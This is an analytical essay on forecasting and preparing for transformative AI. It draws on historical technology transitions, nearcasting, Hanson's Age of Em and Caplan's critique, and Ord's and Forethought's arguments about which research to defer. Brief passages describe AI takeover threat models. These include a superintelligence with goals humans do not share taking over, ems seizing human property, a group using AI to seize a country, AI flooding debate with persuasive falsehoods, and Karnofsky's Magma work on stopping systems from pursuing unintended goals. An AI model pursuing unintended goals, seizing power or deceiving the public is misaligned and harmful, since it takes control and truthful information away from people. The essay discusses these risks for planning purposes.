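| Technology and forecasts | Early effects foreseen | Later effects foreseen | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, 1776–1821 | Harm to some workers, but not that a transition had begun | No: the economists expected growth to end | Cheaper grain imports, but only from 1846 |
| Electricity, 1891 to early 1930s | Savings on coal | Rearranged factories, but expected too soon; dispersed cities, mostly wrong | Some new factories, free help from a utility, Ford's villages |
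| Nuclear weapons, 1933–1945 | The arms race and roughly when rivals would catch up, but not the public's approval or the first bombs' power | Lasting trouble over control, but not hydrogen bombs or decades without nuclear war | Partial secrecy from 1940; no demonstration; failed talks on control |

The engineers' estimates of coal savings and the Chicago scientists' estimate of the Soviet delay support the claim that people can partly forecast the early phase. The economists' prediction of a stationary state and Mumford's prediction of a new industrial geography support the claim that people cannot foresee large changes. But the economists also missed a transition already under way, and the Chicago scientists misjudged a bomb their own project was about to test. Crocker and his colleagues, by contrast, foresaw the rearranged factory decades before it was common.

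The later effects that people foresaw mostly followed from facts that stayed the same. Physics works the same way in every country, rival governments distrust each other, and a machine with its own motor need not stand near a shaft. The effects they missed depended on a new source of energy, a new kind of weapon, or the choices of people whose interests they had misread. This suggests that the labour planner could sort forecasts by what they depend on as well as by phase. She might be right that firms will eventually reorganise their offices around AI, as Dunn was about motors, but wrong about the date by fifteen or twenty years.

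Accurate forecasts were also of limited use. The warning of a nuclear arms race was correct, but it came when the bomb was nearly ready and the government had little time or inclination to change course.

### Rival readings of the same history

People who know this history can still draw opposite lessons about AI from it. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that experts disagree about whether AI will transform society largely because they hold different views of how technology develops, not of AI itself. The experts it calls transformationalists expect AI to match human intelligence soon and change society profoundly. Some sceptics expect slower progress, while others think nobody can usefully predict so far ahead.

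They trace the dispute to whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether innovations will keep pace with the obstacles to further progress. Progress stalls if obstacles multiply faster than innovations, and accelerates if the reverse is true.

In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and inferred a general law of acceleration. In 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams and Ricardo, who foresaw the end of growth because he reasoned from economies that depended on land, both went wrong by extending the pattern they knew best.

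Forecasters often can't tell from the data which pattern to extend. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while another begins almost identically but follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1,000. After five years the first is 32 and the second 31, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. After ten years they are 1,024 and 506, and after fifteen, 32,768 and 970. Fisher and Severini describe a long quarrel of this kind between Kurzweil, who sees exponential growth across the history of technology, and the forecaster Theodore Modis, who sees S-curves. S-curves can mislead too, as when Modis fitted one to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at about 72% of people. In the United States it is now about 92%.

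They also warn that believing in a technology can help bring it about, because people who think it is inevitable will race to have it first. The atomic bomb is a fairly clear case. American scientists pressed for one because they feared a German bomb, and this led the United States to build one, although Germany never did.

Fisher and Severini go too far, though, in suggesting that evidence may never fully answer these questions. As AI systems take over more of AI research, people can measure whether progress speeds up. They are right that anyone who claims certainty about a transformation needs strong evidence, but a planner can decide whether to buy insurance without being certain.

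Their argument is also a reason not to rely on three selected cases. Even if early effects had been easier to foresee in all three, that would happen by chance one time in eight if each case were a coin toss. Only steam led to change on the scale of the industrial revolution. The findings also depend on which forecasters are chosen and where the early phase is taken to end. Replacing Szilard with Rutherford turns the nuclear case into one in which the leading expert failed to foresee even the invention. If the early phase of steam ended in 1820, the economists mostly failed to foresee what came after it, but if it ended in 1850, they failed to foresee the early phase itself.

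## Forecasting the early phase

The engineers who foresaw the electrified factory started with the buildings, machines and customers they knew, imagined changing the source of power, and worked out how factory owners would respond. A planner can forecast the early phase of a new technology in much the same way.

### The procedure

1. Describe today's world, and put a date on the description. This is the baseline.
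2. Add one technological change, specifying what the technology can do and what it costs.
3. List its first effects.
4. For each effect, estimate when the technology will make it possible and how long adoption will then take.
5. Look for effects large enough to alter the baseline for the others, and revise the forecast.
6. Stop at a stated horizon.

Suppose the labour planner wants to know what will happen to the 200,000 people in her country who decide insurance and benefit claims. Her baseline is their situation in October 2026, including their pay, how many leave each year, how long software contracts run, and a law that a person must sign every refusal. She then adds one change, an AI system that can handle a caseworker's whole caseload for a month, with no more mistakes than a typical caseworker and at a tenth of the cost. If she added five changes, each of which might or might not happen,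 she would have 32 scenarios to describe.

Employers will probably stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. If 5% of caseworkers leave each year and nobody replaces them, the workforce shrinks by 23% in five years without any redundancies. The first people to notice would be school-leavers looking for their first office job.

Karnofsky is more comfortable predicting what a technology will do at a given price than which products people will use or how they will live. He makes an exception for technologies so powerful that even their smallest plausible effects would be enormous. Forecasts about self-driving cars went wrong partly because the cars had to outperform human drivers by enough to overcome regulation and habit. For the same reason, a planner can be more confident that some employers will adopt a system that costs a tenth as much as a caseworker than one that costs nine-tenths as much.

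The fifth step, which is easy to skip, is that claimants will have AI systems too. If an appeal takes a minute to write instead of a weekend, appeals might rise from 100,000 a year to a million. If the law requires a person to hear each appeal, and one person can hear 200 a year, the tribunals will need 5,000 people instead of 500. The tribunals will be trying to hire experienced caseworkers when insurers have stopped training them.

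The planner might stop her forecast at the point where half of all benefit claims are settled without a caseworker, because by then parliament may have rewritten the benefits system and she would need a new baseline.

### Estimating when effects will arrive

A technology affects jobs only after someone has built it and employers have adopted it. In this invented example, the capability arrives in 2, 4 or 8 years, and adoption takes another 1, 3 or 6 years. The three values for each delay are equally likely, and the two delays are independent. The table gives the number of years until the effects arrive.

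| | Adoption takes 1 year | Adoption takes 3 years | Adoption takes 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability in 2 years | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Capability in 4 years | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Capability in 8 years | 9 | 11 | 14 |

The chance of effects is one in three within five years (three of the nine cases) and seven in nine within ten. The chance that the capability exists within five years is two in three, so a ministry that confused the capability with its effects would put the chance of effects at twice its true value. It would also be a mistake to plan for year seven, the sum of the two middle guesses, because the chance of effects by then is only four in nine. The chance is that low because the long delays are further from the middle than the short ones.

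The forecast also depends on the assumption that the two delays are independent. Suppose instead that employers adopt an early capability slowly because it surprises them, and a late one quickly because they have had years to prepare. If a 2-year wait for the capability is always followed by 6 years of adoption, a 4-year wait by 3 years, and an 8-year wait by 1 year, the effects arrive after 8, 7 or 9 years. The chance that they arrive within five years is then zero, and the chance that they arrive within ten is 100%, even though the estimates for each delay are unchanged.

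The technology may also speed up its own adoption. AI systems might write the software that connects them to an insurer's old records, and train the people who supervise them. If this halves every adoption time, the chance of effects within five years rises from three in nine to four in nine, and the chance within ten years rises from seven in nine to eight in nine.

The loss of warning time is more serious. Suppose a benefit scheme takes two years to set up and the ministry starts on the day the capability appears. The scheme is ready before the effects in two cases out of three with the original adoption times, but in only one with the halved times. But AI can't halve every delay. If the six-year adoption time comes from a law that parliament is slow to change, only the other two times will shrink, and the chance of effects within five years will stay at one in three.

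In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Toby Ord describes another delay. He compares a newly trained superintelligent system to an exceptionally bright graduate, who could get an entry-level job anywhere but wouldn't yet know how to run Apple. Some of what senior people know comes from relationships and from living through events, and Ord guesses that an AI system could take between six months and 20 years to gain this knowledge, depending on the job. Pooling the experience of many copies could shorten this, but the copies would still have to wait for events that haven't happened yet.

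Adding a third delay to the original example, equally likely to be six months or five years, lowers the chance of effects within five years from one in three to one in eighteen, and within ten years from seven in nine to one in two. Leaving out a delay can therefore distort a forecast badly. Caseworkers are probably near the short end of Ord's range, since most claims close within weeks and a system would soon get feedback on which decisions had gone wrong.

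### Judging which effects come first

The order of the effects matters as well as their dates, because early effects change the conditions for later ones. Forethought suggests five factors for judging the order:

- what each effect requires technically, including whether it needs a breakthrough and whether there are shortcuts
- how much attention and money people are putting into it, and who might resist it
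- how long the technology will take to refine, sell and adopt
- whether the existence of one technology makes it likely that another already exists
- whether funders and developers could deliberately bring one forward

Suppose the planner is comparing the AI caseworker with a robot that can look after a frail patient overnight. The robot needs reliable hands as well as reliable judgement, so on technical requirements the AI caseworker should come first. Investors can also sell its software to thousands of firms without manufacturing anything. But the AI caseworker may face more opposition, because human caseworkers may have a strong union and the law on refusals already protects them, while few patients' relatives would object to a robot that eased a shortage of night nurses.

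Comparing forecasts for the technologies can also expose contradictions. A robot that could be trusted alone with a patient would have to understand speech, keep records and recognise an emergency, so its software could probably do much of a caseworker's job. A planner who gives the robot a 30% chance of existing by 2035 should therefore give casework software at least about the same chance, and if she gives it only 10%, one of her estimates is wrong.

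This reasoning applies to which capabilities exist, but not to which ones people use. If the software is ready in 2028 but parliament takes six years to change the law, its effects will start in 2034. A robot that is ready in 2031 and takes only a year to spread will affect jobs in 2032, two years before the software does. The planner therefore needs to forecast the order in which capabilities arrive separately from the order in which their effects begin.

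The last factor means that a forecast has to account for what the forecaster's own government does. If the health ministry promises to buy 10,000 robots that pass a safety test, manufacturers have a reason to build them sooner. Forethought thinks that the order of effects matters about as much as the date of advanced AI when deciding what to do, but that it has received much less attention. It also expects small transformations to come before big ones, so the first effect on the planner's list may not be the one most worth preparing for.

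### Nearcasting

Karnofsky designed nearcasting for AI strategy, where many actions that would help if AI developed in one way would do harm if it developed in another. It is hard to say which way is more likely when the technology may be decades away, so nearcasting narrows the question by assuming a world much like today's. The usual version also assumes that developers will soon build transformative AI with methods like those they use now. The name comes from nowcasting, such as the news site FiveThirtyEight's projections of who would win an election held that day.

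His own nearcast is about a fictional company called Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within about a year. Magma trains its systems by having people rate their behaviour on a wide range of tasks. It can spend 6 to 24 months making a system safer before releasing it, without a competitor releasing a similar one first. AI already has many commercial uses in this scenario, but it can't yet fully automate science, and nobody understands much of what happens inside the systems.

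With these details fixed, Karnofsky can ask what Magma could do in its extra months to prevent its systems from pursuing goals that nobody intended, and how likely that is to work. He asks whether Magma should deploy a system when it doesn't know how safe the system is or how close its competitors are, and what it should use safe systems for. He also asks which actions today would help most if events went this way, and how the answers would change if the technology took longer or came from different methods.

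A nearcaster can also change one assumption to see how much depends on it. If Magma could delay for only two weeks, it would have no use for a safety test that takes three months, and research on faster tests would become more valuable.

Karnofsky's scenario combines a familiar world with an AI technology about to transform it. He largely accepts the objection that the world will have changed by the time transformative AI arrives, and says the scenario implies a faster jump than he expects. He still thinks the scenario is worth studying, because people would have very little time to work anything out if such a jump happened.

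Forethought worries that people concentrate on this kind of world partly because it is easier to picture. Lizka, who posted Forethought's article on the Effective Altruism Forum, observed that much discussion assumes AI will change little until after some critical moments. A nearcaster can partly correct for this by repeating the exercise with one large change, such as a third of Magma's country being out of work, and seeing which recommendations stay the same, though someone still has to think of the right change.

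One reader also objected to the name "nearcasting" because it gives the method credit that belongs to nowcasting, which has a record of success and quick feedback. The reader proposed "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA, instead. The complaint is fair, because an election forecaster finds out within months how well the method worked, while a nearcast is conditional and may never be tested. If transformative AI arrives in a world very different from the one it assumes, nobody will learn whether the nearcast was any good.

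Karnofsky would not call the feedback even "good". He hopes that people will repeat the exercise as the world changes and learn from how their conclusions shift. This would usefully show whether the conclusions are stable, but stable conclusions can still be wrong. Another reader suggested that nearcasters state their assumptions explicitly and track arguments and rebuttals, so that others can check the reasoning while they wait for evidence.

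### *The Age of Em*

Hanson's 2016 book also assumes one technological change, but works out far more of its consequences. He assumes that developers will scan human brains to make brain emulations, or "ems", and that these will be the first machines able to replace human workers wholesale, probably within about a century. He then applies physics and electrical engineering, followed by economics and business, and finally sociology and psychology. He wants a simple scenario that others can vary, and he describes only the era that ems would begin.

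Many of the book's details come from short chains of reasoning. Employers can copy any em, so they will mostly copy the best workers, and most ems will descend from about a thousand people. An em can run faster than a human brain at a proportionally higher cost, and Hanson expects a typical one to run about a thousand times faster. A fast mind needs a small body because large limbs respond too slowly. The right height shrinks in proportion to the mind's speed, so a typical em with a robot body would be about two millimetres tall.

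Ems would also live in dense cities because they think so fast. A signal takes about half a millisecond each way to travel 100 kilometres through optical fibre. To an em running a thousand times faster than a human, a reply from that distance would seem to come about a second late. Over 5,000 kilometres, the delay would feel like about 50 seconds.

These details depend on one another. If ems ran only a hundred times faster than humans, their bodies would be two centimetres tall and they could live ten times further apart. An error in the assumed speed would therefore make several chapters less accurate.

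Hanson based his estimate of the em economy's growth partly on past transitions between eras and partly on how fast manufacturing can copy itself. Some 3D printers could make about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in about five weeks. From estimates like these, he concluded that present manufacturing could copy itself in a few weeks to a few months. The pattern of past eras suggested that the em economy would double in one week to one month. He used one month throughout the book.

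Hanson has since been less definite about which technology will bring the next era. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, an essay by a critic, quotes him as saying that it may come from brain emulations (ems) or from "more alien" kinds of AI. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he argues that his scenario would still be relevant if ems earned only 10% of the world's income soon after they appeared. This seems right for some of his conclusions but not for others. Ems' wages would still be low because each em would have to compete with its copies. But if other machines earned most of the income, they could have more influence than ems on cities, law and politics.

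### Caplan's criticism

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, thinks it extremely unlikely that anyone will build ems, but he accepted that assumption for the sake of argument and criticized the reasoning that followed. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he argued that Hanson too often infers how ems will behave from how humans behave, when only a tiny, carefully chosen group of humans would become ems. Caplan expects their makers to choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who are content to serve, and to own the copies as slaves, with no property and no say in how they live.

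Hanson had argued that employers would rarely use pain to motivate ems, because employers in advanced industries hardly ever do so now. Caplan replied that free workers would quit if their employers used pain, but slaves can't, and that fear of execution strongly motivated Stalin's nuclear scientists. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson answered that docility and slavery aren't especially productive today, and that he had read the economic literature on slavery and found no reason why all ems would be slaves. He added that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either have to expect good treatment or be killed against their will.

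Evidence from slavery doesn't fully answer Caplan, because no slave owner could search millions of people for the one who worked best in captivity and then copy that person. But Caplan had no direct evidence that employers would choose docile people. Hanson asked him to name highly productive workers who were robot-like in this sense, and said the most productive people he knew were nothing like that.

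Caplan wrote on Econlib (2016) that if he was right about docility, at least 90% of the details in Hanson's book were wrong. Hanson had asked him to compare the book with what tenured social scientists would have produced given the same task. Caplan put it at the 20th percentile for accuracy and at least the 99th for the number of forecasts.

Hanson thought docility mattered much less than this and challenged Caplan to check five pages chosen at random. Caplan drew pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336, from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, and went through them passage by passage in *Hanson's Predictions*. He agreed, for example, that successful firms could displace rivals quickly by copying whole teams. He doubted that em cities would be much larger than ours, because working from home had done little to enlarge cities so far and virtual beings would have little social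 reason to live near each other. He concluded that Hanson was "only 80% wrong".

In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted the same verdicts and found that Caplan disagreed with 12 of 19 passages, or 63%. Caplan had commented on 23 passages, but Hanson set aside four because Caplan had misread two, couldn't judge one, and disputed only the meaning of a word in the other. Six of the 12 disagreements came from Caplan's view that ems would be robot-like. Without those, he would have disagreed with six of the 19, or just under a third.

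Hanson's count favors him in one respect, because three of the seven passages Caplan accepted were ones he called "Very vague, but ok." Without those three, Caplan disagreed with 12 of 16, or 75%, which is close to his original figure. All these percentages measure how much one economist agrees with another, since there is no em society to check the book against.

The recount is most useful for showing how much depends on a single assumption. Half of Caplan's 12 objections hinge on whether he is right about docility. A reader should therefore not count the book's hundreds of details as independent predictions.

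The two economists also disagreed about growth. Caplan thought the monthly doubling that Hanson forecast had almost no chance, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the economy's annual growth rate. Doubling that rate would shorten the economy's doubling time from about 15 years to about seven and a half, still some 90 times longer than a month. Caplan thought zoning, regulation, scarce resources and any essential task that ems did badly would hold growth back. Hanson replied that standard growth models allow much faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers, and that growth rates had twice before jumped more than fiftyfold.

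Caplan's point about bottlenecks is strong. If 95% of the work of building a factory becomes a thousand times faster but the other 5% stays at human speed, the whole job gets only about twenty times faster. Hanson's precedents suggest that people eventually find ways around such limits, but don't show that this could happen within a year or two.

Hanson and Caplan's dispute about whether humans would be safe shows why a forecast needs a clear stopping point. Hanson hoped that ems would let humans keep their property, as working people today let retired people keep theirs. Caplan supposed that each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing that property. Because ems would live through millennia in one human year, he put the chance of seizure at about 40% a year, which corresponds to about a hundred generations. At the typical speed in Hanson's book, a year would contain about forty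 generations of 25 years each, and the chance would be 18%.

In an exchange on Econlib (2016), Hanson replied that he had offered only a reasonable hope that his forecast would hold for the year or two of the em era, and that he could say little about what came after. Caplan answered that his own argument applied within that era. The ems would live through more history in those one or two years than has passed since the fall of the Roman Empire, so the horizon is less cautious than it looks to a human reader. A forecaster has to consider how much could go wrong in that much history.

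### Common errors

Forecasters often write a single storyline and then treat it as what will happen. *Radical Uncertainty*, a study of four scenario-planning exercises in urban and regional planning, argues that planners borrowed the method from business but dropped the use of multiple scenarios, one of its main purposes. A detailed story such as *AI 2027* can be a useful forecast, but planners also need to know what they would do if events went differently.

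One forecaster used random draws to avoid relying on a single storyline. He assigned probabilities to possible developments over the next five years, had a program draw one set of results, and wrote a short account of the resulting world. He then rolled dice to decide whether advanced AI would arrive in the following five years. Before drawing the other developments for that period, he revised their probabilities to fit the world he had just described. A planner who repeated this ten times could test her plans against ten early phases, each with a baseline that changes over time.

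Ord recommends spreading work across different possible arrival dates for transformative AI. His median is 2038, but he can't rule out its arrival within nine months. He accepts that one person may choose a date to work towards, but thinks it is a mistake to treat that date as certain and let everyone else work towards it too.

False precision is harder to notice, because calculations make guesses look like measurements. In the invented example, changing the middle adoption time from three years to four lowers the chance of effects within five years from 33% to 22%. Nobody could estimate an adoption time accurately enough to choose between those figures, so the planner should say "perhaps a quarter or a third". Similarly, Hanson used a doubling time of one month because his calculations needed a definite figure. A reader can easily forget that his own methods gave anything from a week to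 a few months, and that a good economist thought the answer was years.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) forecasts the number of AI systems with traits such as stable goals, a personality and general intelligence, which make them candidates for moral concern. It estimates how many people will adopt these systems in each role, such as companion, secretary or game character, and separately estimates how many the world's AI chips could run. Both methods suggest there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, but Shiller says a 95% range would span several orders of magnitude.

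With a range that wide, the typical outcome and the average can be very different. If there is a 90% chance of one billion such systems and a 10% chance of 100 billion, the average is almost 11 billion, even though one billion is by far the most likely result. Shiller finds that the typical forecast and the average also differ in how the systems are used. Companions and other consumer products make up most of his typical forecast, while simulated people and replacements for office workers contribute most to the average because a few unlikely scenarios include enormous numbers of them. A planner who saw only one of these figures could prepare for the wrong kind of system.

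Shiller is fairly comfortable extending present trends to 2030, but less so after that, because 2035 will depend on what happens in 2030, and 2040 on what happens in 2035. A forecast can also stay in use after its baseline has gone out of date. Karnofsky described his Magma scenario a few months before ChatGPT was released, so anyone using it now would need to check which parts of "today's world" have changed.

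Political change can make a baseline outdated as quickly as technological change can. The United States will hold three presidential elections before Ord's median year of 2038, and he says it is hard to know who will govern the country by then or whether it will still be an ally of Europe. He thinks there would be no point in starting a European project to build transformative AI if it were two years away, but that such a project could be the most important thing to work on if it were ten years away.

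The planner can revise her forecast even when nothing seems to have happened. Suppose two years pass in the invented example and the capability hasn't arrived. She can cross out the first row of the table, which leaves six cases. The chance of effects by the original fifth year falls from one in three to one in six, and by the original tenth year from seven in nine to two in three. She should also ask why the capability is late. If developers are short of electricity, for example, the same shortage may slow adoption, and she will have to change the remaining rows too.

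## Deciding what to prepare for now and what to defer

Even with a good forecast of the early phase, a planner has more questions than her staff can study. Suppose she has ten researchers and a list of forty questions, from next year's training budget to whether most people will still have jobs in 2060. Deferring a question can do no harm, or it can mean losing the only chance to act on the answer.

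### Ord's reasons for waiting and for starting

Toby Ord's 2014 article on nearsightedness gives one main reason to delay work on a distant danger and four reasons to start early.

The reason to delay is that early work can easily turn out not to help. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may discover that AI wasn't the most serious danger, that she had worked on the wrong part of it, that policy would have helped more, or that commercial researchers were going to solve her problem anyway. He thinks specific research could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much now as later. That figure is a guess, but modest doubts are enough to produce one that low. If she has a one in three chance of choosing the right danger, an even chance of choosing the right approach, and an even chance that nobody else would have done the work, her decade of work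 has a one in twelve chance of making a difference.

The first reason to start early is what Ord calls course setting. A movement might be training specialists in one danger when it would do better with generalists, and the sooner it finds out, the fewer people it trains for the wrong job. If the planner's ministry is opening colleges when it should be building a system for paying benefits, each year it takes to discover the mistake could mean another unnecessary college.

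Self-improvement is also more valuable if it comes early. A student who takes a degree at 20 has more years to use it than one who takes it at 50. Ord uses the term only for lasting improvements that need little upkeep, such as better management or a lower risk that an organisation will collapse.

Growth means using labour now to obtain more labour later. An hour's pay invested at a few percent a year might buy two hours of work in two or three decades. An hour spent persuading people to join a cause might produce a hundred hours, because some recruits will persuade others, although this slows once the most willing have joined. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of Giving What We Can, which Ord founded with William MacAskill in 2009. Its members give part of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have joined since. Ord chose a successful example, and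 most new organisations grow far less.

The last reason is what Ord calls serial depth. Some research has stages that must be done in order, just as builders can't start the second storey of a skyscraper until they have finished the first. Ord is least sure of this reason, because examples from business suggest a head start of only a couple of years.

He thinks that growth or course setting now could plausibly produce ten times as much value. If that figure and the "less than a tenth" for specific research share a baseline, an hour today is worth at least a hundred times more when spent on growth or course setting than on specific research. He allows for some early research on specific dangers, but mainly for its indirect effects, since it can show whether a danger is credible, win academic respect, or give supporters something concrete to rally around.

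By Ord's own reasoning, specialist work should get a larger share of the effort today than he suggested in 2014. He then expected to have 25 to 35 years, based on a survey in which the median expert gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. He suggested that people might begin with recruitment and course setting, then build up flexible resources such as money and influence, and do specialist work last. Many forecasts now put human-level AI much sooner. Money invested at 3% a year grows about 2.4-fold in thirty years, but only 1.2-fold in seven. Researchers can also now study systems that resemble the ones they worry about, so they can see more clearly what work is needed.

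Slow projects can still be worthwhile because the arrival date of transformative AI is so uncertain. Ord's 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. He nearly didn't write his book *The Precipice* because he feared that advanced AI might come too soon, but there turned out to be plenty of time. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear up, because it will probably last until the events arrive, when only the crudest responses will still be possible. A planner who defers a question should therefore do so because she expects someone better placed to answer it in time, not because she hopes to be certain by then.

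### The case for early questions

Three Forethought researchers have since given a stronger reason to delay some work, which is that AI systems may do most of it. *Which questions can't we punt?* (Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and Vaintrob, 2026), posted to the Effective Altruism Forum on 23 February 2026, argues that researchers have more open questions about AI strategy than they can answer, but that AI and growing public attention will at some point give the world far more capacity to work on them. Research done today will then add very little, unless it has already influenced a decision or made the later research better or faster. The paper therefore recommends that researchers concentrate on what people need to know before the extra capacity arrives.

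Suppose ten people spend a year studying a question in 2027, and AI systems do the equivalent of a thousand years' work on it in 2032. The ten people will have done about 1% of the total work, with less knowledge of the world of 2032 than the AI systems had. But a minister who must decide in 2029 will have only the ten people's work to rely on.

Forethought argued in a 2025 article on the first type of transformative AI that only people working now can affect the earliest changes, while people who live through the later changes can work on those.

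Most fields contain some urgent questions and some that can be postponed, as these examples from the 2026 post show.

| Field | Questions to postpone | Questions to work on now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker AI systems that could be a step towards later ones |
| AI safety | Plans that assume superintelligence arrives in a world like today's | Dangers from the systems that come before it |
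| Seizures of power | Detailed defences against coups that only very strong AI makes possible | Nearer-term coups, and coalitions to resist later ones |
| Space | How to divide up galaxies | What might happen in space in the middle period |
| Deals with AI systems | Exactly which goals would lead a hostile AI to accept a deal | Whether AI systems able to make deals will appear early |
| AI welfare | How companies should respond to each kind of statement an AI makes about itself | Which early choices will be hard to reverse |

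Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would by default defer any question about the later stages, unless there is a specific reason to work on it now. Importance and neglect aren't reason enough, because questions about the far future often look both important and neglected. They would still ask when each problem is likely to arise, and often spend a little time on a rough answer in case they are wrong to defer it.

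They keep questions about what the early period will be like, what could go wrong in it, what position the world should be in when it ends, and what people can do to get it there. They also keep some foundational questions, such as which AI systems it makes sense to treat as single entities, even though few people need the answers next year. Their reason is that AI may learn to do research with existing concepts before it can invent good new ones. If so, a better concept from a human could improve a great deal of later AI research.

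This exception is reasonable but risky, because researchers could describe almost any favourite subject as foundational. Work on concepts is also slow and hard to evaluate. The labour planner might ask anyone proposing such a project to name the later research it would change. For example, a clearer idea of what counts as a "job" when one person supervises fifty AI systems would affect every employment survey the ministry runs afterwards.

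The argument for deferring is also much stronger for analysis than for practical preparations. AI might do a century's worth of policy analysis in a month, but a country that wants to detect new diseases still has to install equipment and train people to use it. Even for analysis, deferring helps only if the AI's work is good. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues list as an early problem the danger that AI will overwhelm researchers with convincing but worthless work. If that happened, a minister who received a hundred times as many reports would be no better informed, and perhaps less informed.

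### How much later help reduces the value of work today

The most useful criticism came from Ord, in a comment under the post. Ord agreed that the argument works if researchers know which questions will get a hundred times as much attention before anyone needs the answers, but pointed out that they usually don't. AI might advance fastest inside one company that ignores the question, it might improve at engineering before strategy, or a decision might come sooner than expected.

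Let p be the chance that the extra work happens in time. If it does, work today keeps about a hundredth of its value, and if it doesn't, work today keeps all of it. The expected value, as a fraction of what it would be without any later help, is

(1 − p) + p/100

When p is 0.5, this is 0.505, so the prospect of later help roughly halves the value of working now. When p is 0.9, it is 0.109, so the value falls to about a tenth.

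Halving the expected value of work on a late question often isn't enough to change which question a researcher should choose, because the projects open to her can differ in value by more than a factor of two. Suppose she would produce work worth 5 on a late question that suits her and 2 on an early question that doesn't. With a 50% chance of later help, the late question is still worth about 2.5, so she should stay with it. With a 90% chance, it is worth about 0.5, so she should switch. Ord concludes that timing is an important factor in choosing questions but shouldn't automatically rule out late ones.

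He also considered how to divide work among many questions. He assumed logarithmic returns, so each doubling of the work on a question brings the same benefit. The value of one more unit of work is then inversely proportional to the work already done on that question. A fixed amount of work does the most good when the last unit on each question is equally valuable, since otherwise moving a unit from one question to another would help. Each question should therefore get work in proportion to the fraction of its value that remains.

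With a budget of 100 and three equally important questions, the division is as follows, using Ord's rounded fractions.

| Chance that later work replaces today's | Value that remains | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 62.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 31.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 6.25 |

The two questions that AI might take over still get 37.5% of the budget, enough for considerably more than the rough first answers that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend. If the last question were four times as important as the others, its share would rise to 21%.

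These shares apply to everyone's combined work, so a single ministry shouldn't copy them in its own budget. If universities elsewhere have already done 20 units of work on the last question, that question has received more than its share, and the ministry should spend its whole budget on the other two.

The calculation also leaves out moderate amounts of help from AI, as Ord acknowledged. Suppose there is an even chance of a hundredfold increase, and that otherwise AI doubles the total work on the question. One more unit of work today is then worth half as much in the cases where the total only doubles, and its overall value falls to about a quarter instead of a half. The case for deferring may therefore be stronger than Ord's figures suggest, because modest help is probably more likely than none.

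### Whether anyone can be 90% sure

Cotton-Barratt replied that he agreed with the mathematics but had two doubts. He thought anyone studying a late question in case AI help fails should plan specifically for a world where it has failed. That world would probably be in worse shape, and it isn't clear whether people today could do more or less good there. He also thought it might be better to make the failure less likely.

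He also doubted Ord's remark that it is hard to be more than 90% sure of later help. He argued that if AI brings enormous progress in many fields, some things that are difficult today will become very easy, and it is fairly safe to expect people to do them. He suggested that someone living before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that, before anyone reached the moon, people would become much better able to think about space strategy. He wouldn't rely entirely on this view, but he would commit part of the world's research effort to it.

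Ord accepted the advice about planning for a world without AI help, and said it is fairly easy to follow once a project has started. He still thought that few questions justify more than 90% confidence, because many things could go wrong. People outside the AI companies might not have access to the best systems. The analysis might have to come early so that others have time to get used to the ideas. AI might also be much better at engineering than at philosophy.

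If each of these three obstacles has a 10% chance of preventing the help, and they are independent, the chance that it arrives in time is only 73%. To be 90% sure that it will, a planner would have to put each obstacle's chance of preventing it at about 3%. That estimate is plausible for a question such as how to divide distant galaxies, which nobody needs to settle for a very long time, but it is hard to defend for a question that a government may face within ten years.

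The disagreement matters less to a large research budget than to one person's career. If the planner raises her confidence about the last question in the table from 90% to 99%, that question's share of the budget falls from about 6 units out of 100 to a little over 1. This moves only five units, but the value of a career spent on that question falls by four-fifths.

Cotton-Barratt's example also has a weakness, because better thinking comes too late if people have already made the decision it was meant to inform. The world could think about space far better when astronauts landed on the moon in 1969 than it could in 1700, but governments had already agreed the Outer Space Treaty two years before the landing. Its rules have stayed effectively unchanged for nearly sixty years.

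### When deferring fails

In their discussion of this problem in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse start from an argument for deferring nearly everything. The argument is that a superintelligence that does not share human goals will take over and nothing else will matter, while one that does share them can solve the remaining problems. On this view, people today should work only on making superintelligence safe.

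They accept that deferring makes sense in some cases. If AI will soon speed up the search for new drugs, screening chemicals by hand today will make a difference only until then. Nanotechnology will probably come late in the period of rapid progress, so they see limited value in preparing for it now, though they would like a few people to develop expertise in case it affects other problems. But they also describe several situations in which deferring fails.

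Some problems arrive before AI can help solve them. AI may be able to flood public debate with persuasive falsehoods before it can help people govern the systems that produce them. A small group might also use moderately capable AI to seize a country. If the group then controls the superintelligence that comes later, nobody else will be able to use it to restore the old government. People can sometimes postpone a problem. For example, countries could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system until they have had time to consider, with AI's help, how to share what is out there.

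Early rules can also become precedents. Countries are now working out norms for weapons that choose their own targets, and those norms may influence how large their drone armies become. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of space by around 2027, long before anyone needs to allocate another star system. So although researchers can postpone the question of how to divide galaxies, someone has to check that a treaty signed soon doesn't unintentionally settle it.

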